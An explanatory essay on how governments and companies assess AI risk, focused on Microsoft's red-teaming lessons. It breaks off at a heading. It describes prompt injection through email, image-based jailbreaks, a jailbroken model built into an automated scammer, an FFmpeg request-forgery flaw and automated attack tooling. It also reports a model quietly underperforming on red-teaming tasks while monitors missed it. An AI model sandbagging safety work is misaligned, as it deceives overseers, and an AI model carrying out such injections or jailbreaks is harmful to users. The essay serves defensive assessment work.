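# AI risk assessment by governments and companies, and what it takes from industry red teaming

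## What an AI risk assessment is and what red teaming adds

An AI risk assessment is a set procedure for finding what harm an AI system could do, estimating how likely and how severe that harm is, and deciding whether it is acceptable. Companies do these assessments before releasing a model or product. Government bodies publish guidance on how to do them, and researchers at universities and non-profit groups study whether the methods work. One of the most common methods is red teaming, in which testers act as people who might attack the system or be harmed by it.

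In January 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which offered eight lessons to the companies, research institutions and governments then working out how to assess AI risk. It is not obvious how much existing procedures draw on industry experience of this kind, partly because red teaming covers only some of what a risk assessment has to do.

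### The steps, and a wet floor

Risk assessment is much older than AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from general standards. The best known is ISO 31000, which the international standards body ISO offers as guidance to organisations of any size or sector. Organisations cannot be certified against it. The NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, a guide for public agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, follows the same sequence. The everyday example here comes from *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide by IOSH, a professional body for workplace safety.

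Before looking at any particular risk, an organisation sets criteria for how it will measure likelihood and consequence, how it will combine the two into a rating, and how much risk it is prepared to take. It then identifies risks by describing what could happen and why, for example that staff or visitors could slip because the floor is wet. The wet floor is the hazard, a term for anything with the potential to cause harm. The risk, as IOSH defines it, includes both how likely a fall is and how badly it could hurt someone.

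Analysis means rating the risk. The assessor looks at what is already in place, such as a warning sign, and judges the likelihood on a scale from very unlikely to almost certain and the severity on a scale from minor injury to death. IOSH rates the risk from its wet floor as moderate. Evaluation means comparing that rating with the criterion and deciding what to do. The NSW Government guide lists four options: treat the risk, accept it, avoid it by changing or dropping the activity, or share it with someone else, such as an insurer.

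If the decision is to treat the risk, someone cleans up the spill, which removes the hazard. Blocking off the area would only make a slip less likely, and the risk that remains after a measure like that is called the residual risk. Monitoring then means setting a review date and, over the years, recording accidents to check the original rating against. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggests in its *Risk assessment template and examples* that the written record should also show who has to act and by when.

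Strictly speaking, a risk assessment consists only of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. Treatment and monitoring are other parts of risk management, though AI documents often don't make this distinction.

The rating in the middle is a judgement. IOSH warns that ratings help to set priorities but are not exact calculations, and it advises basing them on past experience, accident reports and how often people are exposed to the hazard. For many emerging AI risks, however, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that there is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and behaviour in a controlled test does not always predict behaviour in use. For example, we may know that advanced AI helps with certain hacking tasks without knowing how much more frequent or damaging cyberattacks will become. They use "uncertainty"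 only for cases like this, where nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood, the severity or both.

Assessors have no long record of AI accidents to consult, so they have to get evidence of failure another way, most obviously by causing failures on purpose.

### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming has a long military history. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, instead derives the term from the Soviet Red Army in an interview with The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*. He dates the practice to the 1960s, when analysts at the RAND Corporation, at Harvard and in Robert McNamara's Pentagon were applying war-gaming methods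 to an adversary they knew only in part. Whichever origin of the name is right, the modern practice took shape in the Cold War.

Howard (2020), in *Red team, blue team operations and cybersecurity first principles*, describes one such exercise from the losing side. In 1986 Howard was a young US Army captain whose unit went to a training centre in the California desert. The Army kept a force there that fought by Soviet tactics, so the unit faced a live opponent instead of imagining an attack. This force outmanoeuvred the unit for two weeks. The exercise was meant to let the unit make its mistakes where nobody would die from them.

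Red teaming began to move into computing at about the same time as the RAND simulations. In the 1960s, operators of the first large shared computers realised that outsiders could break into them. According to Howard, the US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an early operating system, and his 1972 report described a method that still underlies penetration testing. The US National Security Agency followed in the 1980s with red teams that probed classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues.

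Security professionals came to distinguish penetration testing from red teaming. A penetration tester looks for any vulnerability, while a red teamer imitates a particular adversary and, in the strict version Howard describes, uses only the techniques that adversary is known to use. The glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US standards institute, also describes a team that emulates a potential adversary's capabilities, with the aim of improving the defence by showing what a successful attack would do.

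Zenko told The Parallax that a red team needs independence because an organisation cannot assess its own work, but that the team will achieve nothing unless the boss wants it there. AI companies face the same tension. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), who work at Microsoft Research, note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees who red-team their own company's products may be unable to refuse a request or raise concerns in public.

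Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. At first the team looked for conventional security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. The term "red teaming" spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its meaning broadened. Gillespie and colleagues write that red teaming generative AI increasingly means provoking a model into hateful, biased or wrong answers before a user does. More than 2,000 volunteers tried this on large language models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. In October of that year, a US executive order required developers of the models it classed as most dangerous to share the results of all their red-team safety tests with the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

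Stretching the term has caused some confusion. CSET's *How to improve AI red teaming*, a 2025 post from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants in its workshop on AI testing knew of no agreed best practices for the work and did not all agree that a red teamer must play an adversary. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a red teamer can also play other roles, and their team includes ordinary users who run into a failure by accident among the roles it plays.

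### The model, the product and the kinds of test

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A product, or system, is what people use, which includes the model, its instructions, the data it can read, the tools it can operate and the filters around it. Risk depends on the product as well as the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same language model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records in a hospital than when it helps someone write fiction.

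Some weaknesses exist only in the product. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their email. The assistant follows the instructions as if the user had given them, and shows the user a malicious link. Testing the model without an inbox could reveal that it tends to obey stray instructions, but not what an attacker gains by it in this product.

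Most exercises nonetheless test a single model in isolation, which CSET attributes to testers' limited time and capacity. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues against this practice from the perspective of computer security, where testers are used to asking which route a real attacker would take and whether there is an easier one. Majumdar and colleagues would widen the exercise further, with a red team that starts before anyone has built anything and asks whether the problem needs AI at all. This is closer to the original military practice than to what most AI companies do, and it is much harder to turn into a test report.

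People also often confuse red teaming with benchmarking, auditing and monitoring. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items scored the same way for every model. It allows comparison but covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. An audit is a formal internal or external review of a model's performance and effects, or of whether an organisation follows its own rules and the applicable standards. Monitoring means observing a system continuously while it is in use, whereas a red-team exercise tests one version of it at one moment.

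The first of these distinctions is the least clear in practice. Automated tools now send models thousands of attack prompts and report a score, which looks much like a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for the more modest view that red teaming is a qualitative method that can come before quantitative tests and help people build them.

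### Which steps red teaming can inform

Red teaming contributes most to identifying risks. A person trying to misuse a new system may discover a harm that nobody has described yet, and that no benchmark could therefore include. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their team helps define new categories of harm in this way, and that such findings can later become benchmark items.

Red teaming's second contribution is to analysis, when the assessor judges how reliable the existing controls are. In AI these are safeguards, meaning any measures intended to prevent harm, such as trained refusals, filters or access limits. A red team tests which of them withstand attack. CSET suggests running the same exercise on a version of the model without safeguards, so that testers can see how much the safeguards contribute. After the developer has made repairs, the team can attack again to get some evidence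 of the residual risk.

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but it does not show how often that weakness will lead to harm. Generative models vary their answers, so the same prompt may fail on the next attempt. Repeating the prompt many times gives a useful success rate for that prompt, but does not measure how many people will send anything similar. Red teamers also choose attempts they expect to work, so their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, is not an estimate of the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

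A red-team test that finds no harmful answers can be strong evidence about common harms but is very weak evidence about rare ones, and the catastrophic harms that worry governments most may well be rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why with a calculation. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one test prompt in a hundred. The chance that 299 independent prompts all produce harmless answers is $0.99^{299}$, or about 5 percent, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence that the true rate is lower. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the same level of evidence requires roughly 300,000 clean prompts, three times what Kaur treats as the feasible maximum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, also warns that a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks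 are low.

Red teaming can only partly establish severity. Many exercises end as soon as the model produces harmful content, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), and reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using an ordinary web search. That comparison is needed to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with other available means. Uplift matters because harmful text adds little risk if anyone could already find it in a library.

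Somebody with authority has to set the criterion for whether a risk is acceptable, and applying it is not the red team's job. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the industry has no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing also requires an earlier value judgment, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can test for it. Gillespie and colleagues complain that companies seldom explain how they make that decision.

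### Tracing what came from industry

Bullwinkel and colleagues addressed companies, governments and research groups, which have different roles in assessing AI risk. Companies can test a model before anyone else sees it, and they usually decide whether to release it. Governments write guidance and sometimes law, and several now run tests through their own institutes. Research groups mostly have less access to models and no power over their release, but they can study how red teaming is done. For example, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public red-teaming events.

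A government or research group can openly draw on industry experience for its procedure, by citing a company's work or saying that it adopted the company's method. Company staff can also help write the procedure or run the tests and pass on what they know, whether or not anyone cites it. Often, though, two documents give similar advice and nothing on record connects them.

Resemblance between a government guide and industry red teaming is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other, because everyone in this field draws on the same older ideas. One of Microsoft's lessons is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that testers should try them first. Years before chatbots were red-teamed, Zenko told The Parallax about red teamers who deliberately used crude attacks because their clients faced them every day. The same recommendation in a government guide could have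 come from Microsoft, a competent penetration tester, or the writers' own common sense.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in July 2024, so neither could have drawn on a paper published in January 2025. Either could still have drawn on Microsoft's practice, which was years old by then. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came after the paper and could have drawn on it, but the dates alone don't show that they did.

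Publication dates can mislead about where a recommendation came from. CSET held a workshop in December 2024 with people from academia, government and the private sector, and later drew on it to recommend that red teams test entire systems. Microsoft's team made the same recommendation in a paper published in January 2025, after the workshop but before CSET published its own recommendation later that year.

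## Microsoft's red team: deciding what to attack and how

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 percent of these were apps and features, 24 percent were models, 16 percent were plugins that connect a model to other software, and 15 percent were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. In about three-quarters of cases, the team was attacking a model already built into a larger system, and much of Microsoft's advice comes from that work.

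### Where the experience comes from

The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teams for ordinary software. Its figures start in 2021, three years after it was formed, when it still worked mainly on application security. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this changed after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and its products increasingly connected language models to databases, tools and outside sources. Users could also talk these models into producing offensive or illegal material. The team therefore devoted a growing share of its operations to what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as hateful, biased or dangerous content, while still looking for ways to steal data and passwords.

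Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counts 67 red team operations in 2024. If the paper counts operations the same way, probably more than half of the work behind its eight lessons took place in that one year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 operations in 2025.

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the AI red team, which is independent of the product teams, tests the models and products that the company designates as high risk, and product teams test the rest themselves. So the lessons come from products that Microsoft considered high risk, not from a random sample. The paper, whose 26 authors all work at Microsoft, supports the lessons with five case studies and some shorter examples. It gives no figures for how often each kind of attack succeeded, so the lessons are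 best read as the judgement of experienced practitioners.

Bullwinkel and colleagues listed the lessons in an abstract in the programme of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference held the month before the paper came out. People writing risk procedures at the end of 2024 could therefore have seen at least the outline.

### A scammer's email, part by part

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, how, through which weakness and with what result. Microsoft's team uses this structure for every operation, which lets it compare data theft with a chatbot's bad advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the structure with an assistant that summarises a user's email and shows the user a scammer's link.

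The system is whatever the team is testing, from end to end. Here it includes both the assistant and the inbox it reads, because the scammer's text reaches the model through the inbox. The actor is the person the red team is playing, here the scammer.

Tactics, techniques and procedures come next, terms that security teams used long before generative AI. A tactic is a stage of the attack, and a technique is a method for completing that stage. A procedure is the exact series of steps that another tester would need to repeat the attack. In the email example, the tactic is to gain initial access to the system, and the technique is prompt injection through outside material. The procedure would record what the scammer sent and what the user then asked the assistant to do. Where it can, the team labels tactics and techniques with codes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks on computer systems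 maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, and from ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart for AI.

The weakness is what makes the attack possible. Language models often fail to distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only process, so the assistant treats a sentence in an email as an instruction. The impact is what happens to the victim afterwards. Here it depends on the link, which might install malware on the user's computer or send their data to the scammer.

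Real operations are rarely this simple. One attack can combine several techniques and exploit several weaknesses, and a single weakness may need more than one fix.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw that later allowed this type of attack on one of Microsoft's own products, Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that can read an employee's email and files. The actor was an outsider who had no access to Copilot and only needed to send the employee an email. The weakness was the same as in the example, but the impact was worse because the outsider could obtain internal information without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot already had a filter for detecting injected prompts. Microsoft's threat model covered this type of attack, but that evidently did not keep the flaw out of the product.

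The actor can also be an ordinary user, a role the team sometimes plays. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a patient's record and the summary includes an allergy that the patient doesn't have. This case fits the same form, even though nobody has attacked anything. The doctor is the actor, the model's tendency to invent details is the weakness, and the wrong treatment is the impact. A security team would traditionally have left this case to somebody else, but a risk assessment has to cover many harms that involve no attacker.

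Once the red team has identified a risk, the product team takes over. Copilot Cowork, for example, is an agent that can send email and schedule meetings for its user. Microsoft reports that the red team helped its sensitive-use reviewers identify the main risks, including prompt injection. The developers then ran their own tests and added safeguards, such as alerting the user to suspected injections and preventing Cowork from accessing data that the user can't. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no numbers, so outsiders can't judge how much risk remained at release.

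### Starting from the damage

The first of the eight lessons is to plan from impact, the last element of the threat model. The team starts with the harm that could follow in the real world and works backwards to how someone could cause it. For the email assistant, a tester might start with a stranger obtaining the user's private messages, then ask what the assistant can read, whether it can send anything out, and whose text reaches it. A tester who started from a favourite jailbreak could spend a week getting the assistant to swear, which would embarrass Microsoft but do the user little harm.

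What a red team tests, and how, depends partly on what the system can do. Larger models can often read text in encodings that smaller ones can't, so disguising a malicious instruction that way may work on a large model but would waste time on a small one. Larger models also tend to know more about hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a small model may not need testing in these areas.

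Some useful abilities are risky in themselves. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 family of language models, it found that the larger versions were generally better at following users' instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may also make those models easier to jailbreak, because a jailbreak is a carefully written instruction. If they are right, a developer can make a model riskier by making it better at following instructions, even without teaching it anything dangerous.

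The rest depends on where people use the system. A model that summarises patient records in a hospital could do serious damage even if it were far less capable than the best models of its time, and a procedure that covers only the most capable models would miss it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare operations planned this way with operations that started from a list of attacks, so it is hard to know how much the method helps. The method also requires somebody to have thought of an impact before the team can work backwards from it, a limit Bullwinkel and colleagues partly concede when they call anticipating real-world impacts difficult.

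### Simple attacks on whole products

The second lesson is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. An attacker who can compute it can adjust an input repeatedly until the model produces the output the attacker wants. These methods have been studied extensively by AI safety researchers, but they take a lot of computing power and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow.

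Bullwinkel and colleagues report that handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that seemed designed to get past a machine-learning detector for phishing (fake pages that steal passwords). The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than optimised ones.

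Their first case study is an attack of this simple kind. The team tested a model that answers in text when given an image and a text prompt. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal. When testers put the request in the image instead, it often complied and produced illegal content, such as advice on identity theft, according to SC Media. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the weakness to insufficient safety training on images, and they don't report a repair.

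A model is usually one component among many, and an attacker can combine weaknesses in several of them. In one operation, Microsoft's red team used manually written prompts first to learn how a product worked internally, and then to make it run code that took private user data out of the system. Testing the model alone would have missed this attack because part of it relied on the surrounding software.

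Later work on agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, supports the same conclusion. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises a year of red teaming them. Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable entry point. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on knowing details of how the agent worked, which testers could often get by asking it.

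The lesson combines two claims. The first is that real attackers mostly use simple methods, which the phishing study and the forums support fairly well. The second is that simple methods work about as well as optimised ones. The evidence for this is mostly the red team's own account, and the team usually tested whole products, where optimised attacks are least convenient.

### Old flaws in new products

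Microsoft's fifth case study involved a flaw in ordinary software rather than in a model. The team found that an AI service that processes video was running an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for handling video files. This left the service open to server-side request forgery, a well-known weakness in which an outsider gets a company's server to send requests to internal machines that the outsider cannot reach directly. By uploading a malicious video, an attacker could have gained access to internal resources and then to higher privileges. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that FFmpeg was updated to a secure version and moved to an isolated environment without network access.

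This case supports the seventh lesson, that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. A red team that only typed prompts into the video service would have missed the flaw. In announcing the paper, Microsoft said that many discussions of AI security overlook existing risks such as outdated components, passwords left in source code and poor encryption.

The case doesn't show that AI made the old flaw worse, though, since a video service without AI would have had the same flaw. Agents are better evidence that AI can make old flaws worse. Microsoft notes that when an ordinary chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, the damage is mostly to its maker's reputation. An agent that reveals them may also show an attacker which tools it has and what triggers its safety checks. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, came out in January 2026, and an audit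 soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and other credentials. Leaked keys are an old problem, but people give agents many keys because agents need them to do their work.

Agents also have new weaknesses. A malicious plugin no longer needs malicious code, because it can contain plain-language instructions that change what the agent does without altering any program. A single successful injection can also plant something in an agent's long-term memory that carries over into later sessions. Microsoft concludes that tests of the model alone will miss several of these failures and that testers have to follow whole tasks from start to finish.

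### Raising the attacker's costs

The last lesson is that securing an AI system never ends. People make mistakes when they build and use systems, and attackers keep trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore borrow a more modest goal from computer security, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

Microsoft's red team uses what it calls a break-fix cycle. The red team attacks the system, others measure the problems it finds, and the product team repairs them. The red team then attacks the repaired version, and the cycle repeats until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this cycle in the safety training of Phi-3.

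The rounds are supposed to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. If each attempt costs the attacker $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, a success takes $1/p$ attempts on average and so costs $c/p$. A repair that cuts $p$ from one in ten to one in a hundred makes each success ten times as expensive.

There is some direct evidence that defences can make attacks take more effort. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that researchers, many of them at Microsoft, ran on a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message its user had not asked for. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences in response to the attacks they had seen and ran a second phase, so the contest was a small break-fix cycle. When the defence was a separate language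 model that checked each email for an attack, participants needed five to six times as many attempts as they did against simpler text filters. Combining several defences also reduced their success considerably.

But the price depends on $c$ as well as $p$. Failed attempts carried no penalty in the contest, so the price stays close to zero even after a sixfold increase. Blocked accounts or a real chance of getting caught may deter an attacker who can generate emails automatically more than a better filter would. Attackers can also lower their costs. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model sort successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families, then used these families to generate 500 new attacks. Of those, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and 10 against GPT-5.2.

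The list of things to test for keeps growing too. In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published a list of the ways agents can fail, and a little over a year later it added seven categories. Microsoft says a year of operations had confirmed some of the original predictions, contradicted others and turned up failures that nobody had expected. An assessment done in early 2025 would now be out of date even if the agent had not changed. To avoid starting from scratch each time, the company has built a tool called RAMPART. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), it turns red-team findings into tests that developers can repeat as a system changes.

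Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how wide a range of attacks a system has to withstand before the break-fix cycles can stop. A company can decide this for each product. A government that wanted to include these cycles in its own procedure would have to define a stopping point or let the developer of the product being tested choose one.

### Attackers with money

The advice to prioritise simple attacks is based on what real adversaries are likely to try. It is less clear whether that reasoning applies to a foreign intelligence service, or to a criminal group that can afford its own researchers.

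According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, attackers rarely use resource-intensive methods because easier ones work. Most models were easy to jailbreak when the paper was written, so hardly anyone had a reason to do more. The second lesson therefore depends on how easy attacks currently are, and the eighth is that developers should make them harder. While the easy methods still work, even a well-resourced attacker will probably use them, so it makes sense to test them first whoever the adversary is. Once a developer has blocked them, most attackers will give up, and those who remain will be the ones with the resources for more effective methods. The second lesson becomes a less reliable guide to the remaining attackers as a developer makes attacks harder.

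Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that no system can withstand an adversary with enough resources. One of their practical objections to optimised attacks is that attackers seldom have full access to the model, but this no longer holds if the developer publishes the model for download or somebody steals it. Microsoft reports that it extended Prompt Shields, its filter against jailbreaks and prompt injection, to detect text that attackers have optimised with gradients.

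The email contest simulates a determined attacker more closely than the phishing study does. Its 839 participants knew in general terms how the defences worked, received feedback on every attempt and competed for prize money. They submitted 208,095 distinct attack texts, of which about 29,000 triggered the forbidden action. About 3,000, or roughly one in 70 of all the texts submitted, did so without any defence detecting them. Skilled, well-informed people can therefore still get through with text they write themselves, which extends the second lesson somewhat beyond casual attackers. But the participants did not have a state's budget, and Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether optimised attacks would have done better.

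The second lesson looks sound for scams, phishing and most data theft. It is also good advice about where to start testing when the concern is a well-funded group seeking help with a weapon or an attack on infrastructure. But if simple attacks fail, the assessor still knows little about what such a group could do, and would have to test attacks that take more resources as well.

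## Microsoft's red team: judging and measuring what it finds

After a red team gets a harmful answer from a product, someone has to judge how bad the answer is and how often the product is likely to give similar ones. Lessons three to six of Microsoft's eight cover this work. Bullwinkel and colleagues use software for much of it, but they don't want software to replace human testers.

### Harms that no benchmark covers

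The third lesson is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because benchmarks cover only known harms and a model's new abilities may bring new ones. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues thought the newest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, so they looked at how a scammer could use a new model.

In this case study, testers jailbroke a language model so that it would accept the goal of scamming someone, and gave it information about persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to readily available software that turns speech into text and text into natural-sounding speech, so that a person could talk to it. The result was a working prototype of an automated scammer.

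The case study lists the impact as a user falling for a scam and losing money or personal data, but it describes no trial in which the system tried to scam anyone. It also doesn't name the model or report how often the jailbreak worked. So we know someone could build such a system, but not whether it would be better at scamming than a person with a script. To find out, researchers would have to compare the system with the tools scammers already have in trials with people, the kind of study *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends.

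At Microsoft, other teams run the standard safety benchmarks, while the red team designs tests for particular applications. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, combines the two kinds of work on a large scale. Public red-teaming competitions supply the attacks, and Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and run each new model on them. They keep the benchmark items private so that developers don't end up training models on them.

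### From an objective to a score

The fourth lesson is that automation can help a red team cover more of the possible risks. Microsoft's free, open-source tool for this is PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe the toolkit's six components in *PyRIT*.

A tester starts with an objective, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a password. A library of datasets supplies prompts and templates, including known jailbreaks. Converters then change each prompt, for example by translating it, rephrasing it or turning it into an image. A component called a target sends the result to the system under test, and a scorer judges the reply as true or false, or on a scale. The memory component stores every exchange, including the original prompt. The orchestrator combines the other five components into an attack.

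The simplest orchestrator sends a long list of prompts and collects the replies. A more elaborate one uses a second language model as an attacker that writes a message, reads the reply and tries again until the scorer reports a success. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password at ten levels of difficulty. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels.

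The team also used PyRIT on Microsoft's Phi-3 models before their release. Over six weeks, the team prepared hundreds of prompts and tested candidate models in 15 categories of harm, including phishing, hate speech and election information. The testers imitated both an unskilled adversary, who simply asks for harmful content, and a somewhat more skilled one, who uses public jailbreaks and disguises requests. PyRIT helped expand the original prompts to more than a thousand, but testers still conducted the more skilled adversary's longer conversations by hand.

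After several rounds of repair, the Phi-3 models produced less harmful content in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that their percentages overstate the problem, because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful answers. The drop between rounds is therefore more informative than the percentage in any one round. But it's unclear how much of the improvement came from red teaming, since there was no version of Phi-3 that had the same safety training without the red team's findings.

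Using a model as the attacker adds a problem that few testers had to consider in 2024. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's model did worse on some safety research tasks, including red teaming, without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. If the attacking model underperforms in this way, the product it attacks will look safer than it is. A tester could check for this by first running the attacker against a product with known weaknesses.

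PyRIT had reached version 1.2.1 by early December 2026. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists a scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand.

### When the automated grader is wrong

PyRIT's first scorers only matched text, for example by checking whether a reply contained a password or treating the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that this was too crude for more complex tests, so the team began using a language model as the judge. The judge sometimes wrongly flagged replies that were off topic or merely sounded dangerous, and it sometimes missed harmful content wrapped in disclaimers and polite language.

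The scorer made the first mistake in the Gandalf test. In one conversation, the chatbot listed the letters in its password without giving the word itself or mentioning that one letter occurs twice, and the scorer counted this as a revealed password. An automated attack stops as soon as the scorer reports a success, so after a mistake like this, the tester records a success that didn't happen and the attacking model can't keep trying for a real one.

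Microsoft has since had people grade several hundred examples, which it uses to test its scorers. Its *Scorer Metrics* includes results for a GPT-4o scorer that counts any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack. This scorer caught 94 percent of the replies that people had marked as successes, but 21 percent of the replies it flagged were false alarms. Another GPT-4o scorer, which answers a true-or-false question about the reply, raised fewer false alarms but missed 45 percent of the successes.

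How much these errors matter depends on how common real successes are. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, which also comes from Microsoft researchers, gives the relationship:

$$\text{expected measured rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate of the attacks, $t$ is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The published figures for the first scorer imply that $t$ is about 0.94 and $f$ about 0.24. If only 1 percent of attacks on a product succeeded, this scorer would report a success rate of about 25 percent. A repair that cut the true rate from 2 percent to 1 percent would lower the reported rate only from 25.7 to 25.0 percent, which would be easy to miss. In practice $f$ may be lower, especially if most replies are plain refusals, but when successful attacks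 are rare, even a small $f$ can produce more false successes than real ones.

The errors can also make two equally safe products look different. In an example from the same paper, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. But it reports a success rate of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

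*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study from outside Microsoft of combined defences against jailbreaks, found that an automated grader was too lenient. One person labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the grader missed 31 percent of the breaches this person found. That figure is probably higher than it would be for typical replies, because the grader had given inconsistent verdicts, or none, on most of the sample. But the person also disagreed with the grader on 17 of 80 replies that it had judged the same way all five times, so running a grader repeatedly doesn't remove errors that it makes consistently.

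### Judgements that need people

The fifth lesson is that people remain crucial to red teaming, and Bullwinkel and colleagues give three main reasons. The first is expertise. They find that a language model can reliably identify hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable at judging content about medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team had to ask specialists to assess content that neither its own members nor a model could evaluate.

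Microsoft's later measurements are consistent with this. They use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. A GPT-4o scorer and human graders reached 0.85 on violent content but only 0.49 on content that could help with cyberattacks, which Microsoft classes as weak agreement. GPT-4o is old by now and a newer model may do better, but a company would still need specialists to check.

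The second reason is culture, including language. When the red team tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, it found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same would hold for languages with less training data.

At least one older model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, gave far more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports the model's results on about 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o graded 9 of the English answers as unsafe and 129 of the Swahili ones. It marked another 94 Swahili answers as invalid, so Llama was often failing in Swahili in other ways too. Testers also need to do more than translate the prompts, because what counts as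 harmful can depend on local politics and customs. A tester from another country may not recognise an insult or a false rumour about an election.

The third reason is that some judgements require emotional intelligence. In the paper's third case study, testers played users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. Each tester exchanged several messages with a chatbot, because a reply that seems harmless on its own may be a bad response to what the user said earlier.

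Bullwinkel and colleagues' case study is mainly about a method that was still in development. The red team was working with Microsoft Research and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these chatbot tests. For each scenario, the guidelines were to give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour and list the possible harms to the user by severity. Without such guidelines, two testers could read the same conversation and reach opposite conclusions. The case study doesn't report what the chatbots answered, how many conversations the testers held or how many went badly.

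This work can also distress the testers, who may see a great deal of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams provide mental health support and let testers stop when they need to.

### Fifty images per prompt

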